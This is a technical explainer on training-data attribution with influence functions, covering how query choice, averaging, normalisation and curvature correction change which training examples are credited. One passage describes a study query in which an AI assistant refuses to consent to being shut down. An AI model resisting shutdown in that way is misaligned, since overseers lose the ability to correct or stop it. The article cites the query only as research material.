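# How the choice of query sequences affects training-data attribution

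## What is training-data attribution, and what is a query?

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behaviour back to examples in its training set. A researcher picks a behaviour, scores how much each training example contributed to it, and reads the highest-scoring examples. Many attribution methods are versions of the influence function, which derives these scores from gradients. These methods require the behaviour to be expressed as a number measured on a particular input. The input and the number together make up a query, and the choice of queries partly determines which examples score highest.

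Suppose a language model reads "The first President of the United States was" and continues with "George Washington". Which training documents made it do that? Grosse, Bae and colleagues ran this query on a 52-billion-parameter model in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). One of the influential sequences they show is about Washington's Thanksgiving proclamations of 1789 and 1795, and his name directly follows the word "President" in it.

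The most direct way to find such documents would be leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one document, training the model again, and measuring how much less probable "George Washington" has become. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) defines attribution as the change in loss after this retraining, and treats it as the ground truth. Nobody can compute it for a large model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), the models have up to 8 billion parameters and the web corpus they were trained on has 365 million passages, so a full set of leave-one-out scores would take 365 million further training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a technique from robust statistics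 to estimate the change from a single trained model.

### The influence score

The formula uses the loss, its gradient and its Hessian. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a language model, it is the sum, over the tokens (words or pieces of words), of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The more sharply it curves in a direction, the less the parameters can move that way before the loss rises substantially.

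L(z) is the training loss on an example z, f(q) is the quantity measured on a query q (the observable), and N is the number of training examples. The influence score then follows in four steps.

1. Training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ). At the minimum the gradient of this average is zero.
2. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ) + ε L(z). The minimum moves to a new place θ(ε), where the gradient of the new sum is zero.
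3. Differentiate that zero-gradient condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The result is H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. Hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z), which says how the parameters move as z gains weight.
4. The chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the observable:

**I(z,q) = −∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)**

Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the formula predicts that leave-one-out retraining would change f(q) by about −I(z,q)/N.

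The sign of a score depends on how f is defined, which causes confusion in this literature. If f is the log-probability of "George Washington", a helpful document raises f and gets a positive score, but if f is the loss on the same words, the document lowers f and gets a negative score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the query loss and drops the minus sign, which is equivalent to using the log-probability and keeping the minus sign. From here on, f always increases with the behaviour, so a loss enters as minus the loss, and a higher score means that the example helps. Scores in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) are read the same way, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

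The factor H⁻¹ corrects for curvature, which can reverse the ranking of training documents. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. If the query's loss gradient is (1, 1) and two training documents have loss gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), a plain dot product gives the documents scores of 2 and 1. Dividing by the curvature changes the scores to 0.2 and 10, because extra weight on the second document moves the model along the flatter direction, where the move does little to raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

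### The parts of a query

Writing a query involves choosing the text, called the query sequence, and which of its tokens count. Grosse and colleagues split each query into a prompt and a completion and measure only the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Chang and colleagues do the same for queries, but sum over every token for training examples. The choice of tokens affects attribution because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so every token that counts contributes to the query's gradient. If every token in "The first President of the United States was George Washington" counted, documents that taught the model to write "States" after "United" would also get credit.

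The remaining choice is the observable, which is usually the log-probability of a completion. The formula works for any differentiable quantity, including those inside the network, so the method can also address questions about circuits. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, made of features and the weights that link them. The idea goes back to a 2020 research programme that, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treated neural networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms.

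The circuit that attribution studies have examined most closely centres on the induction head. An attention head is a component that lets the model draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more probable. In the example from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a second "The cat" leads the head to promote "sat on the mat". The induction head works with an attention head in an earlier layer that tracks which token came before which. According to the paper, "induction head" began as a loose name for several behaviours that tended to occur together, so anyone attributing one to training data first has to decide what to measure.

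*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) replaces f with a probe function, which measures how well a chosen component performs its function over a set of probe sequences. For an induction head, one candidate is the prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The paper also restricts the gradients and the Hessian to the parameters of that component. The formula is otherwise the same as the one above, but it now ranks training data by its effect on that component instead of on a sentence.

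### What the score approximates

The derivation assumes that the parameters have a single best setting, that training has reached it, and that the loss curves upward from there in every direction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains how large networks violate these assumptions. They have many equally good settings, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The Hessian is then singular or has negative curvature in some directions, which leaves the formula undefined.

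Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured the damage. For logistic regression, where the assumptions hold, the scores matched leave-one-out retraining well. For multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks, they matched poorly. Bae and colleagues split the mismatch into five parts, of which three did most of the harm:

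- The formula describes a move from the trained parameters, whereas retraining from scratch may settle in a different minimum (the warm-start gap).
- Practitioners add a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, which pulls the estimate towards the old parameters (the proximity gap).
- If training stopped early, retraining also reflects the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the deleted example (the non-convergence gap).

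The error from using a straight-line approximation and the error from solving the linear system inexactly were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

The scores instead track a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It measures the effect of pushing the finished model towards (or away from) z while penalising changes in its other predictions and in its parameters. The corresponding formula replaces H⁻¹ with (G + λI)⁻¹, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that cannot have negative curvature. Bae and colleagues argue that this quantity is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It is a weaker basis for claims about what happened during training. Grosse and colleagues, who use the same formula, expect it to miss nonlinear training events such as the formation of complex circuits.

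Leave-one-out retraining is itself an imperfect target. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that its results vary with the randomness of retraining and that it can miss the effects of groups of examples. For instance, if a model learned a fact from two near-identical documents, deleting only one of them may change nothing.

### Three ways to handle the curvature

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to store. Published methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the matrix.

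Gradient similarity compares the query's gradient directly with the training example's, usually by cosine similarity. It takes the least compute because it leaves out the correction.

K-FAC treats each layer separately and estimates the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to re-estimate the curvature along each of the directions those matrices define. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer-perceptron layers and held the attention parameters fixed, so their scores leave out the training data's effect on attention heads.

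TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, rescales each gradient using statistics from the optimiser, compresses it by random projection to 65,536 numbers, corrects it with a matrix of typical gradient products, and scales it to unit length. The matrix combines gradients from the training data and the evaluation queries to reduce the effect of whatever all the queries share, such as a common template. A TrackStar score therefore depends on the query's own gradient and, through the matrix, on the whole set of queries, so adding or dropping some queries can change the scores for the rest.

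In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2-type models, K-FAC was best at recovering the relevant training data for four grammatical phenomena, TrackStar was best for facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. In a small check with 16 query pairs per phenomenon, K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked candidate sentences almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But the batching scheme of Grosse and colleagues, which uses uncompressed training gradients, had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the compressed versions. Some of the disagreement between two published rankings may therefore come from the attribution method or its implementation rather than the queries.

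Compute also limits how many queries a study can evaluate. Grosse and colleagues have to recompute the training gradients for every new batch of queries. TrackStar stores compressed gradients once and reuses them, which let Chang and colleagues evaluate 5,415 factual queries. Earlier work on models of that size had evaluated fewer than a hundred.

### Retraining tests and keyword search

Attribution scores are estimates, and the strongest way to check them is to retrain the model. Chen and colleagues take the highest-scoring training examples, at most 10% of the total, and retrain with those examples either masked out or duplicated. They compare the result with runs that mask or duplicate the same number of random examples. Sindlinger and colleagues instead start by filtering out every sentence they can detect that has some property. They train one model with those sentences and another without,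 and keep the queries that only the full model gets right. They then check whether the influence scores point to the removed sentences, which are the correct answers to the extent that the filter is accurate.

A failed retraining test does not always mean the ranking is wrong. The influence formula describes the effect of a tiny change in the weight of one example, and Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that the approximation can be inaccurate when a whole group is removed at once. For models too expensive to retrain, Chang and colleagues instead use what they call a tail-patch. They train the finished model for one extra step on a single retrieved passage, then measure the change in the probability of the target text. This measures the passage's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during pretraining.

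The other yardstick is BM25, a keyword-ranking formula from search engines that does not use the model. It scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. In the variant that Grosse and colleagues use, the score is a sum over the tokens that the query and document share, each weighted by log((C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1), where C is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the token. In a corpus of a million documents, a token found in ten of them has a weight of about 11.5, and a token found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. An influence ranking that does no better than BM25 at finding relevant data may reflect little more than shared vocabulary.

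Grosse and colleagues also sometimes used BM25 as a filter. To save computation, they calculated influence scores only for the 10,000 sequences that ranked highest by keyword overlap with the query. They caution that when two queries then produce different influential sequences, the difference may come from the filter rather than the model.

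## Why does changing the query change which examples are credited?

Only one factor in the influence formula depends on the query. If u(z) = −H⁻¹∇L(z) is the direction in which the parameters move when training example z gains weight, the score is

**I(z,q) = ∇f(q) · u(z)**

The trained model and its data determine u(z), so it is the same for every query. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) and TrackStar both rely on this to reuse stored training gradients for every later query. A new query changes only the query gradient, ∇f(q). Doubling the length of this vector doubles every score without changing the ranking, but changing its direction can reorder the whole corpus.

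The score is also linear in the query gradient. Suppose a researcher averages the observable over m queries, so that f̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ f(qᵢ). The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and therefore

**I(z, f̄) = (1/m) Σᵢ I(z, qᵢ)**

A training example's influence on an average of queries equals the average of its influences on each query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the sum of losses over a test set as one possible observable, and the sum ranks training examples exactly as the mean does. They also argue that using a single test example biases attribution towards that example's wording. A model with two parameters can show how this can happen.

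### Three training examples and a few queries

In a simple example with H = I, the scores are plain dot products. The first axis represents wording and the second represents the behaviour under study. Three training examples have u(A) = (4, 1), u(B) = (0, 3) and u(C) = (−4, 1). B has only a behaviour component. A and C each have a small behaviour component and a large wording component, but their wording styles are opposite.

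| Query gradient | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | 3 | −3 | A |
| (−1, 1) | −3 | 3 | 5 | C |
| Mean of these two: (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 | B |
| Mean of (1, 1) and (0.8, 1): (0.9, 1) | 4.6 | 3 | −2.6 | A |
| (1, 1) minus (1, 0): (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 | B |

B comes second on each of the first two queries and first only on their average, where the wording components cancel. The average also hides that A's score of 1 combines a strong positive effect on one query with a negative effect on the other. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) treats such cancellation as a fault of averaging and proposes adding up ranks instead. Here, adding ranks would not single out B, because A, B and C would each total 4. Whether cancellation is a fault depends on whether the opposing effects come from the behaviour or the wording.

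Averaging the second pair of queries, (1, 1) and (0.8, 1), still ranks A first because they share their wording. For a query (w, 1), where w is the wording component, A scores 4w + 1 and B scores 3, so A ranks higher whenever w is above 0.5. Averaging a thousand queries with wording components between 0.8 and 1 would still put A first.

Subtraction can remove the contribution of shared wording. The vector (1, 0) is the gradient for the other member of a minimal pair, which has the same wording without the behaviour. Because influence is linear, the influence contrast equals the influence on the difference between the two observables, and that difference has gradient (0, 1). The match need not be exact. If the partner's gradient is (0.7, 0), the difference is (0.3, 1), and B still scores higher than A, 3 to 2.2. The next section describes experiments with minimal pairs that test how well this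 works on real text.

### How many queries an average needs

A probe set is a sample of the queries that could express the behaviour, so a ranking of training examples based on it is an estimate. Its error is easiest to derive for two training examples, a and b.

1. For each query, let D = I(a,q) − I(b,q). Over the whole population of queries, D has mean Δ > 0 and standard deviation s, so a belongs above b.
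2. The average of D over m independent queries also has mean Δ, but its standard deviation is s/√m.
3. By the central limit theorem, this average is approximately normal when m is large enough. It falls below zero, which puts b above a, with probability of about

**Φ(−Δ√m / s)**

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For Δ = 0.2 and s = 1, the two examples come out in the wrong order 26% of the time with 10 queries and 2% of the time with 100.

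We can check the approximation with the three-example model. If each query's wording component is +1 or −1 with equal chance, B's lead over A on each query has mean 2 and standard deviation 4. The formula gives A a 5.7% chance of beating B after ten queries, and counting the cases directly gives 5.5% (56 out of 1,024).

The probability of misordering two examples depends on the square root of m, so halving the gap Δ between them quadruples the number of queries needed to order them equally reliably. If Δ is 0.02 instead of 0.2, a hundred queries still give the wrong order 42% of the time, and reducing that to 2% takes ten thousand queries.

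A large corpus makes this much worse. Suppose one relevant document competes with a million unrelated ones, each with a true mean score 0.2 lower, and s is again 1. After 100 queries, each unrelated document has about a 2.3% chance of ranking above the relevant one, so about 23,000 of them are expected to do so. Reducing that number to one would take roughly 565 queries, though this estimate is uncertain because the normal approximation is least reliable so far out in the tail.

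Influence scores measured on real models allow for many near-ties. On a 22-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, with the rest spread over the other 99%. They suspect that this crude measure understates the concentration. For most queries they examined on the 52-billion-parameter model, the highest scores followed a power law, in which a few examples score far above the others and the gaps between successive scores then narrow quickly.

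As an example of such a tail, suppose that the true score at rank r is 1/√r, that s is 0.1 and that the researcher averages over 100 queries. The first two examples are 0.29 apart, which is 29 times the standard error of 0.01, so they practically never swap. Ranks 10 and 11 swap about 7% of the time. Ranks 100 and 101 swap 48% of the time, and about 40 examples have scores within one standard error of the cutoff for the top 100. The top-k overlap between two probe sets can therefore be low even when both agree on the strongest examples. A later section covers how far measured rankings behave this way.

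All of this assumes independent queries. Queries written from one template are not independent, since a training example that happens to suit the template gains on every one of them. If the values of D for any two queries have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

**s² [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m**

which approaches ρs² as m grows, and not zero. With ρ = 0.1, no number of queries can do better than ten independent ones. In the example with Δ = 0.2 and s = 1, the error would never fall below 26%.

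### What averaging leaves in place

Each query's gradient has a part that all the queries share and a part specific to that query. Averaging the gradients shrinks the specific parts and keeps the shared part. The researcher hopes the shared part reflects the behaviour being studied, but it also reflects anything else the queries have in common, such as language, length, layout or answer format.

In fine-tuning data, the similarity between examples' gradients depends heavily on answer format. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, a choice of four letters, and JSON (a structured data format). They took 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets and compared the gradients of the loss on the answers. Datasets from different benchmarks with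 the same kind of answer had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise. Datasets from the same benchmark with different kinds of format had a similarity of about zero, as did datasets that shared neither task nor format. The pattern held for models of 1 to 13 billion parameters from four families, and at checkpoints throughout pretraining.

Averaging over a probe set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects would therefore remove much of the subject matter and keep the multiple-choice format. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in the published output of LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning data by its gradient similarity to a target benchmark. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, LESS selected single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. For BBH, whose target examples contain step-by-step reasoning, it selected step-by-step answers at 2.4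 times their share, or 1.7 times under a broader definition of such answers.

As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, data in the right format often improves benchmark scores, so these selections may suit the purpose of LESS. But they are a problem for someone who reads them as evidence of where a skill came from. The cosine measurements used short answers and no curvature correction, so they are only indirect evidence about influence rankings over pretraining documents.

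Fact tracing shows this more directly. Chang and colleagues wrote their factual queries from templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Even after a curvature correction based on training gradients, many of the top passages largely mimicked the template. TrackStar's correction matrix also includes the query gradients, which reduced the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest components the queries shared, out of about 65,000. With this change, mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact) rose from 0.295 to 0.365 in a search over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

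That remedy works because the queries share a template but each concerns a different fact. When a set of queries is meant to represent one behaviour, the queries share that behaviour as well, so the same correction could suppress it. Varying the wording across queries, or subtracting a partner query with the same wording, avoids this risk.

### When the same examples top every list

Rankings can also change too little when the query changes. A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so an example with a very large u(z) can score highly on queries it is barely related to.

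We can show this in the small model by adding a third axis for something that every query contains a little of, such as ordinary English grammar. The queries become (1, 1, 0.2) and (−1, 1, 0.2), and a new training example D has u(D) = (0, 0, 50). The other three training examples have zero on the new axis. D scores 10 on both queries and on their mean, so it ranks first in all three lists, and adding more queries of this kind would not change that.

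Outliers and mislabelled examples often behave like D, because a model predicts them badly and their gradients are large. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10, a set of small labelled photographs, and listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places on these lists, so each appeared on about ten lists on average. The network gave the correct labels of these images a mean probability of only 0.511. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also reports that plain influence functions tend to return atypical images.

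Barshan and colleagues' solution is relative influence, which limits how much an example may change the model as a whole. Among all the reweightings that move the parameters by no more than a fixed distance, they look for the one that changes the query's loss most. This amounts to dividing each score by the length of the parameter change:

**θ-relative influence = I(z,q) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖**

A second version, ℓ-relative influence, limits the expected change in the model's log-probabilities. It divides the influence by √I(z,z), where I(z,z) is the training example's influence on itself. The result is a cosine similarity between curvature-corrected gradients, whereas plain influence is a projection whose length depends on the size of the training gradient.

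In the small model, dividing each training example's score by the example's length reduces D's score from 10 to 0.2 on every query. For the query (1, 1, 0.2), A then scores 1.21 and B scores 1. A still ranks above B because normalising the training examples does not remove the effect of the query's wording. The scores remain linear in the query because the denominator does not depend on the query, so averaging the two queries still cancels that effect and ranks B first.

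On CIFAR10, relative influence chose an average of 26,430 different images for the same 50,000 places, and the model gave their correct labels a mean probability of 0.928. Separately, Barshan and colleagues retrained a logistic regression on handwritten digits after removing the top example for each of 100 test digits. Removing the examples chosen by relative influence changed the parameters and training losses about a tenth as much as removing those chosen by plain influence, which shows that they were more specific to their queries, as intended.

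The effect is even larger in language models, where long documents tend to have large gradients. When Chang and colleagues searched their web corpus with plain dot products, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.003, and many of the results were long and irrelevant. Scaling the gradients to unit length raised it to 0.252. It also raised the average gain in the target answer's probability in the tail-patch test from 0.04% to 1.95%, even though normalisation marks down passages with large overall effects. Chang and colleagues conclude that the large gradients were contributing mostly noise.

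Normalisation changes what a score means. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) describe a "low-loss penalty" in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, where examples that the model already predicts confidently have small gradients and so always look uninfluential. Their renormalised influence replaces every gradient with a unit vector before applying the curvature correction. But they point out that gradient size affects training. A normalised ranking shows which examples are most specific to the query, and these need not be the examples whose removal would most change the model's output on it.

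The bias can also shift from favouring long texts to favouring short ones. In factual experiments on Wikipedia, Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top ten results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments named a correct entity. The researchers attribute this to normalisation, since a single name makes up much of the gradient of a very short text.

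### A mean of cosines is not the cosine of a mean

Scaling query gradients to unit length doesn't affect a ranking based on one query, but it can change the ranking when a researcher combines several. Averaging the cosines gives every query the same weight, while averaging the raw gradients and then taking one cosine gives more weight to queries with longer gradients.

In the two-parameter model with queries (1, 1) and (−1, 1), B's cosine with each query is 0.71, so its mean cosine is also 0.71. Its cosine with the mean query, (0, 1), is 1. A's corresponding scores are 0.17 and 0.24. B ranks above A by both measures because the two queries have equal length. If the first query is ten times as long, (10, 10), the individual cosines do not change, and B still leads A by 0.71 to 0.17 on mean cosine. But the mean of the raw gradients becomes (4.5, 5.5), and A's cosine with that vector is 0.80,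 while B's is 0.77. The first query's large gradient has moved A, which shares that query's wording, back to the top. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* calls this problem "dominance".

The size of a mean cosine also depends on how varied the queries are. Kim and colleagues model each example's gradient as a direction common to its dataset plus independent noise. For two datasets with common directions μ₁ and μ₂, the expected mean cosine over all pairs of examples is then

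**cos(μ₁, μ₂) · √(c₁c₂)**

where c₁ and c₂ are the mean cosines between different examples within each dataset. If both are 0.1, an alignment of 0.4 between the common directions appears as a mean cosine of only 0.04. A low average score can therefore come from a varied probe set even when the training data is closely related to the behaviour. For one probe set, the variety of the queries scales every training example's score by the same factor and cannot alter the ranking, but it makes raw averages from two probe sets hard to compare.

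### How curvature changes the difference between queries

The examples so far have used H = I. A curvature correction effectively divides each component of the gradient by h + λ, where h is the curvature in that direction and λ is the constant that makes the matrix invertible. The correction therefore shrinks the difference between two queries' scores if the queries differ along a sharply curved direction, and enlarges it if they differ along a flat one.

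Ignoring λ, if the wording axis has curvature 4 and the behaviour axis has curvature 1, then A, B and C score 2, 3 and 0 on the query (1, 1), and 0, 3 and 2 on (−1, 1). B comes first on both, so no averaging is needed. If the wording axis instead has curvature 1/4, the scores on (1, 1) become 17, 3 and −15. The average over the two opposite wordings is still 1, 3 and 1, but a random sample needs many more wordings to balance out. By the sampling formula, limiting the chance that A beats B to 5% takes about 11 queries when H = I and about 173 when the wording axis has curvature 1/4.

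Which case applies to a given feature depends on the training data. According to *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021), the training data strongly determines the parameters along directions of high curvature, while the gradients of unrepresentative examples may lie along nearly flat directions. If so, the correction should reduce differences in common phrasing and magnify differences in rare names or unusual layouts. It would also magnify a template that is common among the queries but rare in the training corpus. This may be why template-like passages remained after Chang and colleagues' first correction, which used only training gradients.

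The constant λ limits the magnification. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, so the flattest direction gets at most 11 times the weight of a direction with average curvature. A larger λ makes the weights more equal, which brings the ranking closer to one based on plain dot products.

The correction can also determine whether a ranking depends on the query at all. Grosse and colleagues compared the top sequences from EK-FAC and from uncorrected dot products on an 810-million-parameter model, without normalising either. The dot products returned sequences with no noticeable relation to the query, while the EK-FAC sequences clearly shared tokens with it.

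## Does a single query find data about the behaviour or data that shares its wording?

A training sequence that shares tokens with the query may or may not have taught the model the behaviour. For example, documents about the first president usually contain the name "George Washington", but so do directions to the George Washington Bridge. To distinguish sequences that taught the behaviour from those that only share the query's wording, researchers need either texts in which wording and behaviour can vary separately, or an independent list of the training examples that the behaviour depends on. Experiments of both kinds suggest that the top of a single query's ranking contains both types of sequence, in proportions that differ widely between behaviours.

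### Facts and keyword search

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) drew up such a list for facts. They fine-tuned mT5-base, a pretrained language model, on Wikipedia sentences with one entity blanked out, then kept the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The model presumably learned these facts from the fine-tuning sentences that state them, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences first.

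The gradient method they tested, TracIn, adds up gradient similarities across several checkpoints saved during training. Its best mean reciprocal rank was 0.62, against 0.78 for BM25. The set-up even favoured TracIn, which only had to pick out the true sentences from among at most 300 distractors, while BM25 would have scored the same against the full set of sentences.

The order reversed on invented facts, where TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88. Akyürek and colleagues made up 5,000 entities with four names each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and paraphrased the relations between them, so that a query and the sentence stating the fact shared fewer words. Among the first ten results, 99.5% of TracIn's were correct, compared with 52% of BM25's. Shared vocabulary therefore seems to explain part of BM25's lead on real facts. But the invented facts also removed a second problem, saturation.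 If a model nearly knows a fact before fine-tuning, its loss on that fact is already low, so the gradients are small and TracIn has little to detect. Because the experiment changed both conditions at once, it does not show how much each mattered.

The small pool of distractors mattered a great deal. *TRAK* (2023) applied another gradient method to the same benchmark. When Chang and colleagues replicated it with 300 distractors per query, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but this fell to 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences. They blame this mostly on the quantity TRAK measures in place of the loss and on its lack of normalisation.

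Their own method, TrackStar, did far better but still did worse than keyword search, scoring 0.338 over the full web corpus against 0.687 for BM25. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise a similar result from Ruis and colleagues (2025), who used EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Chang and colleagues argue that whether a passage states a fact is different from whether it influences a prediction. In the tail-patch test, one training step on a passage that TrackStar retrieved from the web corpus raised the probability of the target text by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for a passage that BM25 retrieved. Among the Wikipedia sentences, the average increase was 0.90% for those TrackStar retrieved and 0.52% for those annotated as stating the fact.

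This test favours gradient methods, though. A single training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient, as rescaled by the optimiser. The gain in the target's log-probability is approximately a dot product between the passage's gradient and the query's, which is close to what TrackStar ranks by. The result is therefore only weak evidence of where the model learned the fact.

### Word order and model size

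The influence formula needs only a text's gradient to score it, so it can also score texts that were never in the training set. Grosse and colleagues used this to test many made-up training sentences, varying one thing at a time. They measured each sentence's influence on a query about an invented country, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the completion "Zorald Pfaff".

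Rewording a sentence had little effect on its influence as long as it kept the meaning and the name came last. Leaving the name out reduced the influence to almost nothing. Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", also reduced it considerably. Deleting the description of the office did not change the remaining influence, so that influence came from the name alone. A second query, about an invented substance called gleem, showed the same pattern.

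The score tracks the behaviour measured in the query, which is producing the name after reading the description, more closely than it tracks shared keywords or the fact itself. BM25 ignores word order, so it would score both versions equally, and both versions state the same fact. But a sentence that begins with the name does not directly train a left-to-right model to produce the name from the description.

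Grosse and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which the network's lower layers represent the words already read and its upper layers predict what comes next, so the two word orders update different parameters. Their scores, like other influence scores, describe the finished model and not the course of its training.

Translation showed the same effect. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 sequences put the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order of the languages cut the influence by at least a factor of ten. The drop was smaller in their printed example, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English added little after the swap.

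The balance between wording and meaning also seems to depend on model size. In one query, a dialogue, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. On a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but little else, and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few tokens with the query but had a related theme. In one, the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and in another a man is close to dying of thirst in a desert.

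These are readings of selected examples, with no count of how often each kind occurs. A measurement by Chang and colleagues suggests the same pattern. TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank on facts rose with model size and the amount of training, so more of its top results stated the fact.

Even for large models, some queries still find training data with matching wording. Grosse and colleagues ran six queries that continue famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, and the top results contained the passages themselves. The results also depended on which layers they examined. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the top sequences for the lower and upper layers repeated the phrase "consumer price index", while the top sequence for the middle layers was a general guide to economic statistics.

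### A test with the answer removed

Unlike these experiments, the retraining study by Sindlinger and colleagues checked which pretraining examples a behaviour depended on, for four points of English grammar and a set of facts. It compares a model trained on the full corpus with a filtered model, which starts from the same parameters but is trained without the sentences that have a given property. The queries are minimal pairs, and Sindlinger and colleagues keep a pair only if the full model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence than to the incorrect one and the filtered model does not. For each pair kept, they rank training sentences by influence on the full model and count how many of the top ten were removed for the filtered model.

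The grammatical properties were:

- **Existential "there" with a quantifier:** "There are few cars" is correct and "There are all cars" is not.
- **Wh-islands:** "Which girls ran?" is correct and "Which ran girls?" is not.
- **Negative polarity items:** words such as "anymore" and "ever" normally need a negation or a question nearby. "I'm not playing anymore" is correct and "I'm playing anymore" is not.
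- **Reflexive pronouns:** "The boy hurt himself" is correct and "The boy hurt herself" is not.

The GPT-2-style models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. Models trained on up to 1.3 billion tokens had 125 million parameters, and those trained on more had 356 million.

To study facts, Sindlinger and colleagues also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The queries came from a benchmark of relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, each worded in three ways. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings. They used only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences.

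Filtering worked much better for grammar than for facts. With 5.6 billion tokens, removing reflexive pronouns lowered accuracy on them from 75.0% to 49.9%, the level of guessing. On Wikipedia, removing the sentences behind the known facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. That left 261 facts that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

Another 158 facts changed in the opposite direction, with only the filtered model getting them right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to interference between answers. For example, removing "Warsaw" also removes a competing wrong answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance may also be involved, because they trained each model only once and with the data in a different order. If so, some of the 261 facts probably changed by chance too, which would make the removed sentences the wrong answer key for them. The same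 goes for reflexives, where 354 pairs changed in the expected direction and 103 changed in the other, for which Sindlinger and colleagues have no explanation.

### How much of the top ten had the property

The table gives the results for the model with 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show what percentage of the top ten sentences had the property when ranked by the influence contrast.

| Property | Accuracy, full and filtered | Pairs kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
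|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1, 91.3 | 69 of 1,000 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0, 54.0 | 33 of 100 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7, 44.5 | 191 of 1,000 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0, 49.9 | 354 of 1,000 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

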